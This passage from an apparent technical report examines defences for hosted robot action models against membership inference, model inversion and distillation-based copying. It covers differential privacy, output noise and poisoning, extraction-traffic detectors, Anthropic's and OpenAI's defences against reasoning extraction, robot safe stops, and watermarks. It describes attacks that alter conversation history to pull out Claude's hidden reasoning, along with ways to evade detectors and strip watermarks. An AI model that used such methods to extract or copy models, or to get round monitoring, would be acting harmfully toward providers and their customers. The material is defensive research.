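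The provider can calculate the noise from the input and a secret key, so an exact repeat returns the same answer. This doesn't help against nearly identical queries, although limits on each account can make large numbers of them easier to notice.

### Fewer passes and fewer copies

Averaging doesn't help if the model has retained less. The simplest way to make it retain less is to stop training earlier, but OpenVLA's success rate was ten points lower at the stage when the membership test had an AUC of 0.80. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), which compared three kinds of robot policy on five simulated tasks, also found that success generally rose with more passes over the data. The speed of improvement varied by policy and task, so no fixed number of passes suits every model.

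Some late training may add leakage without much benefit. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) followed 70 training runs for a low-cost arm and examined ten checkpoints from each. Loss on the training demonstrations kept falling through the last checkpoint for every type of model. For ACT, the regression model, error on held-out demonstrations fell by a few percent early on and then stayed flat. Further training only widened the gap between training and held-out error, which membership tests rely on.

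A provider can therefore save several versions during training, run the membership audit on each and choose the earliest one that performs well enough. It has to measure performance with robot trials, because in the same study the models trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but had the lowest success rates on the real arm. Training on very little data can harm both privacy and performance.

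Removing duplicates should help for the same reason as making fewer training passes. In the OLMo 2 experiment, papers became much easier to detect the more often the model had trained on them. A robot recording can appear several times if a developer merges public datasets that overlap, or repeats rare tasks on purpose. If the dataset has three copies of a recording and training makes four passes, the model trains on that recording 12 times.

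Deleting exact copies from the training data probably does little harm to performance. Deciding whether to delete near-copies is harder, because 40 attempts at picking up the same cup can teach the robot to cope with small differences in its position. The evidence on repetition comes from language models, so a provider should compare the success rates of robot models trained with and without the near-copies.

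### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. Suppose two training sets, D and D′, differ only in that one of them contains a certain record. Let M be a training method that uses some randomness, and let S be any set of models it might produce. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

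P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means the two training sets lead to almost the same distribution of models. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and it needs to be far below one divided by the number of records. With 200 demonstrations, a δ of 0.01 would permit a method that published each demonstration with 1% probability, which averages two published demonstrations.

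The limit on membership tests follows directly. Choose any test for the record and let S be the set of models on which the test flags it. If D contains the record, P(M(D) ∈ S) is the true positive rate. If D′ doesn't contain it, P(M(D′) ∈ S) is the false positive rate. The definition then becomes

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

At a 1% false positive rate, no test can find more than about 2.7% of members with ε = 1, 7.4% with ε = 2, or 55% with ε = 4, plus δ in each case. The action-error test found about 70% on OpenVLA without protection. When ε is above about 4.6, the formula gives a limit of more than 100%, so it guarantees no protection at that false positive rate.

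A flag can still be informative. If half the candidates are members and a test performs as well as ε = 2 allows, about 88% of its flags are correct, but it misses more than 92% of members. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, about 7% of the same test's flags are correct.

The guarantee covers everything anyone later computes from the model, including its answers to any number of queries, so averaging repeated answers can't weaken it.

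### From single steps to whole demonstrations

Developers usually apply differential privacy with DP-SGD, a modified version of ordinary training. It computes the gradient for each example separately, shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length, and then adds enough random noise to hide the contribution of any one example.

If an example is a single moment of a recording, this protects only that moment. A demonstration with 150 moments can change the result 150 times. Adding the moments one by one multiplies the allowed difference by e^ε each time, so for the whole demonstration the worst-case limit is

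e^(150ε).

With ε = 2 for each moment, the exponent is 300, which makes the guarantee worthless. To get a total of 2 this way, each moment would need an ε of about 0.013. Duplicates cause the same problem, since three copies of a demonstration count as three records.

Rio, Barlier and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the whole recording as one record. In each round, their method selects each of K recordings with probability q and computes a separate update from each selected recording. It shortens long updates to C, adds them up, divides by qK and adds noise with a standard deviation of

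σ = zC / (qK)

to every weight. A larger z gives more privacy.

With a small dataset, the noise given by this formula can be much larger than the useful update. With z = 1, C = 1 and q = 0.1, the noise on each weight is 0.05 for 200 recordings and 0.00033 for 30,000. In a model with a million weights, the total noise typically has a length of about 50 for 200 recordings and 0.33 for 30,000, while the useful update is typically no longer than 1. Fine-tuning only a small part of the model reduces the total noise, because fewer weights receive it.

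A customer who contributes 40 demonstrations may want protection for all of them together. The provider then has to treat everything from that customer as one record, which leaves even fewer records to mask any one customer's contribution. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) protects each expert's data as a whole in this way. Its method looks for the opening parts of recordings on which the experts agree, and it recovered much of the performance that an adapted DP-SGD had lost. On two tasks, these shared parts were enough without any DP-SGD. The method might suit robot tasks that many people perform in the same way, but it would help less with one factory's unusual assembly step.

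### What private training costs

Rio and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks: controlling a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up from below. They first trained a private model of how each system moves, then trained the controller using that model as a simulator. The table gives the controller's return as a share of the return from an ordinary method without privacy.

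| Task | Weaker privacy | Stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 103% (ε = 22.3) | 98% (ε = 5.1) |
| Balancing a pole | 84% (ε = 85.0) | 78% (ε = 8.2) |
| Swinging up a pole | 96% (ε = 94.2) | 87% (ε = 17.0) |

The losses look moderate, but the protection is only moderate too. At a 1% false positive rate, even the smallest ε, 5.1, sets no useful limit on the share of members a test can find. At 0.1%, it limits that share to about 16%, plus δ, but the ε values for the other two tasks still set no useful limit. Rio and colleagues argue that large values can be adequate in practice, because the definition assumes an attacker who knows much more than a real one would. They did not test this argument by attacking their controllers, which they left for future work.

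An existing dataset for the swing-up task contained only 40 recordings, so the researchers generated 30,000, which a customer can't easily do with a real arm. Their method performed worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with more inputs and outputs, and an action model that uses camera images is far more complicated still.

Results from language models suggest two further difficulties. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that private fine-tuning generally needs large datasets and large batches. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) found that privacy reduced performance only slightly on mathematics tasks where even ordinary training improved the model by only three to four points. The loss seemed larger on a task where the model had more to learn. Customers often fine-tune an action model because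 it can't yet do their task, so they would probably see the larger loss.

A provider with a few hundred demonstrations should therefore expect a strong privacy guarantee to reduce the robot's performance a lot, and should measure the loss before promising one. Keeping the data out of the shared model may reduce performance less. If the sensitive part is a customer's preferences, the provider can also require a password for the behaviour that reveals them. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) describes a robot that assembled meals in a user's preferred order only when it received that user's password. This hides the preference from other customers, but it doesn't give the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy.

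### Certified privacy when the model answers

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect a classifier without retraining it. The method is meant to give every input within a distance R of the query the same label, so that an attacker who makes small changes to an image learns nothing from the answers.

The server adds random noise to N copies of the image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let σ be the size of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of that label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The protected distance is

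R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.064. If the server estimates these bounds with 99% confidence, an attacker who sees the label can distinguish the query from another input within distance R at most 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The researchers tested the method against an inversion attack on a face classifier that returned only labels. Without protection, the attack succeeded for 73% of the targeted people. With 100 noisy copies per query, the success rate fell to 21% while the classifier kept 98.4% accuracy. Stronger noise cut the success rate to 4% but reduced accuracy further. The server always returned a label in these tests, even when it couldn't certify the distance, so the figures measure practical resistance and are not guaranteed limits.

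Reducing the attack's success to 17% with DP-SGD lowered the model's accuracy to 61.7%, while Jin and colleagues' method reached 17% with 95.0% accuracy. But the DP-SGD models used ε values above three million, which give no meaningful privacy guarantee. The comparison therefore shows which method blocked this attack at a tolerable accuracy, but provides little evidence about differential privacy at settings strong enough for its guarantee to be meaningful.

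The main drawback is the extra computation. With 100 copies per query, the example arm's 3,600 queries an hour would become 360,000 model evaluations. The method also needs a small set of possible answers to vote on. It could suit a planner that chooses between a few tools, or a service that returns only "grasp" or "release". But an arm that received exactly the same command for every similar image couldn't correct a small error in its position.

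This defence doesn't stop copying either. When Jin and colleagues let an attacker train a surrogate on a protected image classifier's answers, the surrogate's accuracy fell along with the classifier's. Small differences between neighbouring inputs matter for inversion, but an attacker copying the model can learn its general pattern without them.

### Spoiling the surrogate's training

Output poisoning changes the answers in ways that should mislead a model trained on them. In a method called prediction poisoning, the server mixes its true probabilities y with a misleading set η:

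y′ = (1 − α)y + αη.

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) explains that the server chooses η so that the surrogate's gradient points as far as possible from the direction the true answer would give. A larger α harms the surrogate more but also makes the answers less accurate for everyone. To limit this loss for honest customers, adaptive misinformation gives misleading answers only to inputs that look unlike the training data.

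Someone copying a model can defeat many of these methods by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the top label. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) notes this weakness in a defence that always keeps the top label correct. *Attackers Can Do Better* finds that protected image classifiers return the same label as unprotected ones for about 99% of the data, and concludes that no current defence of this kind stops copying from labels alone.

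A motor command has no label that could stay correct while the rest changes, so poisoning has to change the movement. Researchers have tried two ways of limiting the harm:

- Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, make a game-playing controller choose worse actions at random, within a limit on how much performance it may lose. They report that this hinders copying in Atari games. If each bad choice is independent, however, the better action will still stand out when a similar situation recurs.
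- Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train several controllers that each perform well but that together make poor training data. A surrogate trained on all of them may learn an average that works for none, as with demonstrators who pass a cup on different sides. The defence would fail if the copier could sort the recordings by controller.

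The random-action defence against copying small controllers has the clearest measurements. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025) reports that without the defence, the attack reduced the gap between the attacker's estimate of realistic inputs and the real distribution by 75 to 83%. With it, the gap grew by 6 to 9%. The defence still offers little protection against a customer who can record real inputs.

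Any kind of poisoning, like random commands, can endanger an honest customer's robot. A provider should instead refuse the request or stop the robot safely, even if a refusal helps a copier.

### Hosted and on-robot deployment

All the output changes work only if the provider controls the software that produces the answer. If the model runs on the robot, someone who gets past the hardware's protection can turn off the dropout, noise or voting. They can also copy the weights instead of training a surrogate. With access to the log-probabilities and the ability to compute gradients, they can carry out the stronger membership and inversion attacks.

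Changes to training still offer protection after someone steals the weights, because a model that has retained less about a demonstration reveals less about it. A differential privacy guarantee applies to the weights as well as the answers. A provider that expects to ship its model should therefore work on the training data and the hardware before it changes the outputs.

Encrypted storage and a processor that runs only approved software make the weights harder to take, but the robot has to decrypt them to use them, and its owner may have years to try to extract them. The provider can also limit what a thief would gain by shipping a smaller model that performs only the customer's task and keeping the general one on its servers, or by running the planner in the cloud and only the action model on the robot.

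Hosting the model keeps the weights from customers and lets the provider fix a leak for everyone at once. But the robot then depends on a fast, reliable connection, and images of the customer's home or factory leave the site. A customer who cares most about the privacy of its images may therefore prefer local inference, which the provider resists because it would expose the weights.

A provider of a hosted action model can first withhold log-probabilities and remove exact duplicates from the training data, since neither should noticeably worsen the robot's performance. It can then compare dropout, random decoding and earlier stopping on its own tasks. Private training is worthwhile mainly when a demonstration is sensitive, there are many others to hide it among, and the provider can't leave it out.

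| Protection | Threat it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding log-probabilities | Recovery of the last layer; likelihood tests | No loss of movement quality; customers lose a measure of confidence |
| Dropout or random decoding | Membership tests on single steps | From nothing to about three points of task success at the best settings in one simulated test |
| Noise or coarse rounding | Membership tests on single steps | Sharp loss of task success |
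| Fewer passes over the data | Membership tests; memorised movements | Ten points of task success when OpenVLA stopped very early |
| Removing duplicates | Membership tests; memorised records | Probably little for exact copies; unknown for near-copies |
| Differential privacy for whole demonstrations | Any attack on one demonstration, even with the weights | 2–22% of the return on three small tasks, with weak guarantees and large datasets |
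| Voting over noisy inputs | Inversion through labels | 100 evaluations per query and 1.6 points of accuracy in one test; unsuitable for continuous commands |
| Output poisoning | Copying by someone without realistic inputs | Wrong and possibly dangerous movements for misjudged customers |
| Hosting the model | Direct theft of the weights | Network delay, dependence on the connection, and customer images leaving the site |

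## Detecting extraction in API traffic

Copying a model through its API takes many queries, and a provider can look for patterns in them without changing any answers. A detector for language-model traffic, published in June 2026, caught every batch that contained only extraction queries and raised few false alarms. It was much less reliable when most queries in a batch were legitimate. Robot traffic provides more signals because a real arm takes time to move, but using them would also flag legitimate customers who run simulators. A provider that acts on a false alarm could stop a robot in the middle of a movement.

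### Why single queries look ordinary

Someone trying to copy a model can send exactly the same query as an ordinary customer. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it saw copiers use, that instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An ordinary business might send the same prompt. The copying became clear only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A single query to a robot control model, such as a picture of a cup with the instruction "pick up the cup", would look just as harmless.

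Detectors examine many queries together. Two early detectors, PRADA (2019) and SEAT (2021), were designed for image classifiers. PRADA measured the distance from each query to the most similar earlier one and assumed that, for honest customers, these distances follow a normal distribution. SEAT looked for accounts that sent many pairs of similar images, because attackers often made new queries by slightly altering old ones.

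These assumptions failed on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) found that PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest query streams and 49.0% of extraction streams, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest accounts and 15.0% of extraction accounts. Someone copying a language model can use natural sentences from Wikipedia, which needn't be variations of one another. The distances between honest queries also don't reliably follow a normal distribution.

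### Comparing a batch with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues instead compare a batch of incoming queries with past queries from honest customers. Their method needs no examples of attacks. An embedding model first turns each query into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The detector then takes a batch of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account, several accounts or the whole service.

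The similarity of two queries with embeddings x and y is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2b²),

which equals 1 if the embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant b controls how quickly it falls, and the researchers average the results for four values of b. The window's score, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

average similarity within the window + average similarity within the honest batch − 2 × average similarity between the two.

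Suppose the average similarity within the honest batch is 0.60. A new window of honest queries might also average 0.60, both within the window and to the honest batch, for a score of 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0. A copier's queries are often more alike. If they average 0.80 within the window and 0.65 to the honest batch, the score is 0.80 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.10.

To set the threshold, the researchers compared pairs of honest batches 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the scores. This threshold should flag about 5% of honest windows, and it flagged 5.3% when they compared each window with a single honest batch. Averaging the score over 20 honest batches removed much of the random variation and reduced false alarms to 0.3%.

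The tests covered 14 pairings of extraction queries with honest ones. The extraction queries came from four published attacks, including MeaeQ, and consisted of medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The honest queries included film reviews, news stories and medical questions from real chatbot conversations. The table compares the detector with Mahalanobis distance, an older method that measures how far each query lies from the centre of honest traffic and averages the distances.

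| Extraction queries in the window | Windows flagged by MMD | Windows flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The weak result at 5% follows from the formula. If extraction queries make up a share ρ of the window, the expected score is ρ² times that of a window containing only extraction queries, which at 5% is 1/400. Larger windows help because they reduce random variation in the scores of honest traffic. On five of the pairings, the detector caught 1.2% of windows with 5% extraction queries when each window held 100 queries, and 74.4% when it held 1,500.

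An outsider can try to make extraction queries resemble normal traffic more closely, but in a single test, the copied model's agreement with the target model fell from 78% to about 70%.

The detector also depends on a clean record of honest traffic. When extraction queries made up 1% of that record, the share of windows it caught at the 5% level fell from 60% to 31%. When they made up 5%, the detector flagged 63% of honest windows, because it was comparing them with a mixture of honest and extraction traffic. A provider therefore shouldn't add recent traffic to the record automatically.

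At ten million queries a day, the service would fill about 6,700 windows, so a 0.3% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms a day, which a small team could review. The real number could be higher, because customers change what they ask over time and the test windows usually drew their legitimate queries from a single dataset. Liu and colleagues didn't test live traffic, multi-turn conversations, or tool calls, so a provider of a robot planner would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own service.

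### Anthropic's defences in October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) describes a broader set of defences. They follow the campaigns the company disclosed in February and focus on Claude's written reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes the company as calling this reasoning the most valuable data for a copier.

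Some defences restrict what customers can do with records of a model's reasoning. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns an encrypted record called a thinking block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people trying to copy the model altered earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal the hidden reasoning. On the models covered, the API now checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these differ, the API returns an error unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed.

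This rule covers every account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but for Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. On some models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account, which makes it harder for a copier to keep using the same records from a new account after a ban. Honest customers also have to adapt if their software shortens old messages or changes the available tools during a conversation.

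A two-stage classifier blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning. Anthropic also looks for signs that separate accounts belong together. In the February campaigns, it found accounts with shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. It also found a proxy network (a service that resells access) that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers. Linking accounts lets a detector like the one above score the copier's queries together instead of among everyone else's.

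Anthropic also bans or limits the accounts it identifies. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, says the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that some bans came within two hours of an operation starting. Since 24 September, the company has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

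### What the company's figures measure

Anthropic estimates that the new methods left copiers with 90 to 99% less data, and describes this as early evidence. In The Straits Times, the company specifies that the data are reasoning tokens and puts the classifier system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and KultureGeek notes that they don't amount to an independent audit.

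The estimate covers extraction of reasoning on Anthropic's own platform. It doesn't measure how much ordinary answer text copiers still collect, what they get from other providers, or how much worse their models have become. Anthropic also can't directly count extraction it failed to recognise, which could be missing from the figures both before and after the change. Even a 99% reduction may leave enough reasoning to teach a model a narrow skill, since 1,000 examples of a Gemini model's reasoning improved another model's mathematics.

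OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test of automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning a model had generated while answering an earlier prompt. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. The test did not measure how much data real copiers obtain.

Even a false-positive rate below 0.1% can block many legitimate requests on a busy service. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that receives ten million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that a legitimate customer can be charged for a blocked request without getting an answer.

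As with membership tests, most of the requests a classifier blocks can be legitimate even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose one in 1,000 of ten million requests is an extraction attempt. A classifier that catches 90% of those attempts and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% correctly blocks 9,000 requests and wrongly blocks almost 10,000.

A provider can tolerate more mistakes if it only flags traffic for review, because checking a wrong flag takes some staff time, whereas wrongly blocking a robot's traffic can stop a production line. Anthropic has a system of this kind for other forms of misuse, in which Claude assesses a conversation after answering and the system blocks nothing by itself. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags,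 with a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Signals from a physical robot

A language-model customer can send a thousand unrelated questions at once, but a real robot has one body, and its next action depends on its current position. The checks below are based on that difference. They come from reasoning about the example arm and have no measured error rates, because the detector experiments above used only text.

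**Rate.** The example arm sends 86,400 queries if it runs for 24 hours, or twice as many if it requests each new chunk halfway through the old one. A provider can ask each customer how many robots it has and how often they request a chunk, calculate the expected number of queries, and set a limit slightly above it. An account registered for one such arm shouldn't send a million queries a day.

Such a limit would mainly restrict people who don't use a real robot. Five million queries, the smallest number in the experiments on copying small controllers, would take 58 days at one query per second. A hosted walking controller that answers 50 times a second would gain little protection, because five million queries take only 28 hours at its normal rate. The limit also does little to prevent someone from copying a single task. They could collect the 360,000 answers from 100 robot-hours in just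 over four days without exceeding one query per second.

**Continuity between actions and observations.** The server knows the commands it returned, so it can predict roughly where the arm should be when the next query arrives. Let q be the joint angles in the new query and q̂ the angles the arm should have reached after the commands it executed. The mismatch is

r = ‖q − q̂‖.

If one joint was at 10 degrees and the chunk moves it steadily to 22 degrees, the joint should be at about 16 degrees when the arm has executed half the commands and requests a new chunk. A reading of 15.5 could be ordinary lag, but 48 needs another explanation. The customer's software has to report how many commands the arm executed, or the server has to estimate the number from the time between queries.

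Camera images should also change consistently from one query to the next. The view from a wrist camera should move with the arm, while a fixed camera should keep showing the same bench. A live camera rarely produces two identical images in a row, because its sensor adds slightly different noise to each one. Exact repeats could therefore indicate that someone is averaging many answers to the same query, or changing one joint reading slightly to measure how the model's output responds.

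These checks should work best against random inputs and replayed datasets. They should also react when the copier drives the arm with a surrogate and queries the target only to record its commands, because the arm doesn't follow those commands. The mismatch would shrink as the surrogate improved. Continuity is a weaker signal of a membership test. When someone replays a demonstration, r depends mostly on the difference between the model's commands and the recorded ones, which is usually smallest for demonstrations in the training data. The check could therefore miss the recordings the model reproduces best.

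**Device identity.** If each robot has a secret key in a protected chip, it can sign its queries. The server can then reject unknown devices and detect when one robot seems to be in two places at once. A signature shows that the query passed through a device with the key, but not that the images came from that device's camera. A provider whose customers bring robots from many manufacturers may be unable to install such chips. It then has to rely more on checking customers' identities, which it can do during an application process like Physical Intelligence's.

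Someone copying the model who uses a registered arm and executes every response would pass all of these checks. A customer that says it packs one kind of box but sends pictures of hundreds of kitchens still deserves a closer look, but traffic from someone copying only the box-packing task would look like any other factory's.

### Which honest customers would be flagged?

Many honest customers send traffic that doesn't look like one robot running continuously. A simulation developer may run hundreds of virtual arms in parallel, faster than real time, and reset them after every attempt. A fleet operator may start 50 robots at the start of a shift, using the same instruction and payment method for all of them, so their traffic resembles that of a network of coordinated accounts.

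| Check | Traffic it might reveal | Honest customers it might flag |
|---|---|---|
| Query rate | Mass queries without a robot | Simulation developers; controllers that request chunks often |
| Joint angles against earlier commands | Random inputs; replayed recordings; an arm driven by a surrogate | Customers whose safety software changes commands; operators who take over by hand |
| Continuity between images | Public datasets; exact repeats | Developers who test with old recordings; robots with a frozen camera |
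| Device identity | One robot's key used in several places | Laboratories that replace a robot's computer |
| Links between accounts | A copier spread over many accounts | Fleets; contractors who run robots for several clients |

The provider can avoid many of these flags by letting customers register simulators and fleets in advance, with separate limits. Simulator accounts need particular attention because they allow many queries without the cost of a real robot. For these accounts, the provider could verify the customer's identity more thoroughly and limit the total number of queries instead of requiring continuous motion.

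A detector based on MMD would also need a different threshold. At one query per second, 1,500 queries from the example arm cover 25 minutes, perhaps all at the same bench. These images would look abnormal compared with a random mix of all customers' images, even if the customer were honest. The provider should instead measure how much whole sessions from honest robots differ from one another and set the threshold from that. Neighbouring images are so alike that each session counts as roughly one independent sample, so calibration needs many robots and sites.

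### Blocking a robot that is moving

A blocked chatbot request produces an error message, but a blocked robot query can leave an arm without its next action chunk while it is carrying a glass or moving towards a person. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a robot in legitimate use that sends 3,600 queries an hour would have 3.6 of them wrongly refused each hour if errors were spread evenly, or one every 17 minutes. Limiting wrong refusals to one per month of eight-hour working days would require a rate below about one in 630,000. A classifier accurate enough for a language-model API could therefore be unusable for blocking individual robot queries.

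Stopping also takes time. A joint turning at 60 degrees per second that can decelerate at 120 degrees per second squared needs half a second to stop and turns another 15 degrees, while the example arm executes 25 commands. If an arm waits until its chunk ends before requesting another, it has no commands left when a refusal arrives, so its own controller must be able to stop it without the server.

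The right way to stop depends on the robot and what it is doing. An arm with an empty gripper may slow down and hold its position. One that is pressing on a part may first have to release the pressure, and a humanoid could fall if its motors lost power. The customer needs to define and test a safe stop for each robot before the robot starts work. The customer needs a safe stop anyway, because a lost connection leaves the robot in the same situation. The customer can test it by disconnecting the network at different points in a task, under controlled conditions, and checking that the robot stops safely each time.

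The API can return a clear refusal that the robot's software can't mistake for a motor command or a slow reply. For most suspicious traffic, the provider can also let the robot finish its current task, refuse to start another and ask a person to review the account. If the task takes five minutes and the robot sends one query per second, someone who is copying the model gains at most 300 more answers, less than 0.1% of the 360,000 in the 100-hour example.

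## Proving that a model is a copy

Traffic logs can show that a customer collected many answers, but not what the customer did with them. To prove that a rival's robot runs a copied model, the owner has to test that model or watch the robot. Researchers can recognise a watermarked controller from less than a minute of movement, as long as the robot still runs the owner's software. If the rival has instead trained a surrogate model on the collected answers, the best-hidden watermark tested on action models disappears. The law on such copying is unsettled in the United States and the European Union.

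### How CoNoCo marks a robot's movements

In December 2025, Amir and colleagues published what they describe as the first watermark that an auditor can read without access to the robot. Their method, Colored Noise Coherency (CoNoCo), works on controllers that add some randomness to each command. At step k, such a controller computes

aₖ = μₖ + σₖ × εₖ,

where μₖ is the average command for the current observation, σₖ is the size of the variation, and εₖ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

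CoNoCo replaces ε with noise that only the owner can reproduce:

1. A secret seed starts a pseudorandom number generator, which always gives the same sequence for the same seed.
2. A filter keeps the part of that sequence within a secret band of frequencies, such as 0.1 to 1.5 cycles a second.
3. The software rescales the result to a standard deviation of 1 and uses it in place of ε.

Amir and colleagues prove that each marked command, taken alone, has the same probability distribution as an unmarked one. A very simple filter shows why. If X is the original noise and the filter adds neighbouring values, the new noise is

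Wₖ = (Xₖ + Xₖ₋₁) / √2.

Its mean is still 0 and its variance is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, but each value now has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, whereas the original values were independent.

The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will perform a whole task equally well. The researchers found no loss of performance on most tasks, but in the pendulum-balancing task their first choice of band made the controller worse. Switching to a lower band solved the problem. An owner has to check the effect on performance for each robot.

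### Reading the mark from outside

An auditor with the key tracks the robot in the recording and estimates its speed in each direction or at each joint. The auditor then regenerates W, stretches it to match each command rate the robot might be using, and measures how strongly it is related to the observed movement within the secret band. The detection score is the highest average over these rates.

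The measure, called coherency, works like a correlation computed separately at each frequency. It ranges from 0 to 1. A heavy arm may respond to a command more weakly and later than a light one, but if it responds in the same way throughout, this doesn't reduce the coherency. Other movements and camera noise do. If S is the power of the watermark in the recording divided by the power of everything else at that frequency, then

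coherency² = S / (S + 1).

With equal power, the coherency is 0.71. If everything else is nine times as strong, it is 0.32.

Unrelated signals also show some coherency by chance, and more of it in short recordings. In one setting, the researchers divided 5,000 measurements into windows of 64. With about 78 separate windows, two unrelated signals would have an average coherency of about 0.1. A recording a quarter as long would roughly double that.

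| Robot | Task and commands | What the auditor observed | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMaster, a real wheeled robot | Drive to random points; speeds | Motion-capture cameras | 50 seconds |
| Simulated navigation robot | Drive to random points; forces | Onboard sensors or rendered video | 50 seconds |
| Simulated pendulum | Balance; forces | Onboard sensors or rendered video | 25 seconds |
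| HalfCheetah | Run; joint torques | Onboard sensors or rendered video | 50 seconds |

Each test covered about 1,000 commands, where detection levelled off in most settings. Amir and colleagues report near-perfect detection on the three simulated robots, including from video. On the real robot, CoNoCo was among the best of the four methods they compared. They plot detections against false alarms but don't give a single detection rate.

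The RoboMaster experiment consisted of 40 tests each of the marked and unmarked controllers. Even if none of the unmarked runs had raised a false alarm, the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 7%. At that rate, detecting the mark would be weak evidence in a lawsuit, although an owner could collect more recordings.

The researchers also tried to detect the mark with the wrong key, which matters if several companies use the method. One competing watermark was about as easy to detect as CoNoCo, but they could also detect it with the wrong key, so one company could have claimed another's robot.

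The filming conditions were favourable, with simulated video from a fixed camera that always had a full view of the robot. Detection still worked with large changes in viewing angle and some missing frames, but the researchers didn't test robots partly hidden behind people or equipment. CoNoCo also needs a controller with randomness, so it can't mark a regression model that always gives the same output for the same input.

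### A mark for flow-matching models

The controllers in those tests were small and produced an average command plus noise. A flow-matching model instead starts from noise and turns it into a chunk. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* uses that starting noise for a different watermark. For a few secretly chosen chunks in each attempt at a task, the server computes

z′ = √(1 − β²) × z + β × r,

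where z is ordinary noise, r is noise generated from the owner's key, and β sets the strength of the mark. The result has the same distribution as z. The main tests used β = 1, so the marked chunks started from r alone.

To check a suspect robot, the owner records the commands sent to its motors and searches for the starting noise that would make the owner's model produce them. If that noise resembles r, the robot is probably running the owner's model. This check requires authorised access to the robot, whereas CoNoCo requires only a recording.

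The researchers tested π0.5 and LingBot-VA, a model that predicts the future scene before choosing an action, on two sets of simulated tasks. Sixteen attempts were enough to detect every marked model at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. On π0.5, a single attempt gave an AUC of only 0.85 to 0.90. Marking the models changed task success by −4 to +7 points, with no consistent loss.

In one of the four combinations, up to 2.4% of unmarked runs raised a false alarm, more than the nominal rate. At a stricter threshold, about one wrong key in 1,000 still passed, so someone who tried 1,000 keys on an innocent company's robot could expect a match. An owner can show that they didn't search for a matching key by depositing a dated copy of their key with a third party before any dispute.

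If each customer's answers carry a different key, the owner can also find out whose access a reseller is using. With 16 attempts, the test identified the right key out of 33 in all four combinations. The mark survived ordinary fine-tuning as long as the suspect kept using the marked noise.

### Why distillation removes these marks

Amir and colleagues accept that distillation might remove CoNoCo, because a surrogate only approximates the original. They didn't test this. They rely instead on the high cost of copying, discussed earlier.

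The researchers tested the watermark for flow-matching models this way, training students on marked answers and running them with ordinary noise. The AUC fell to 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA, which is no better than chance. The key produces different noise for every attempt, so the student has no repeated pattern to learn. The same should apply to CoNoCo if the surrogate learns the average command and the amount of variation, then draws its own noise.

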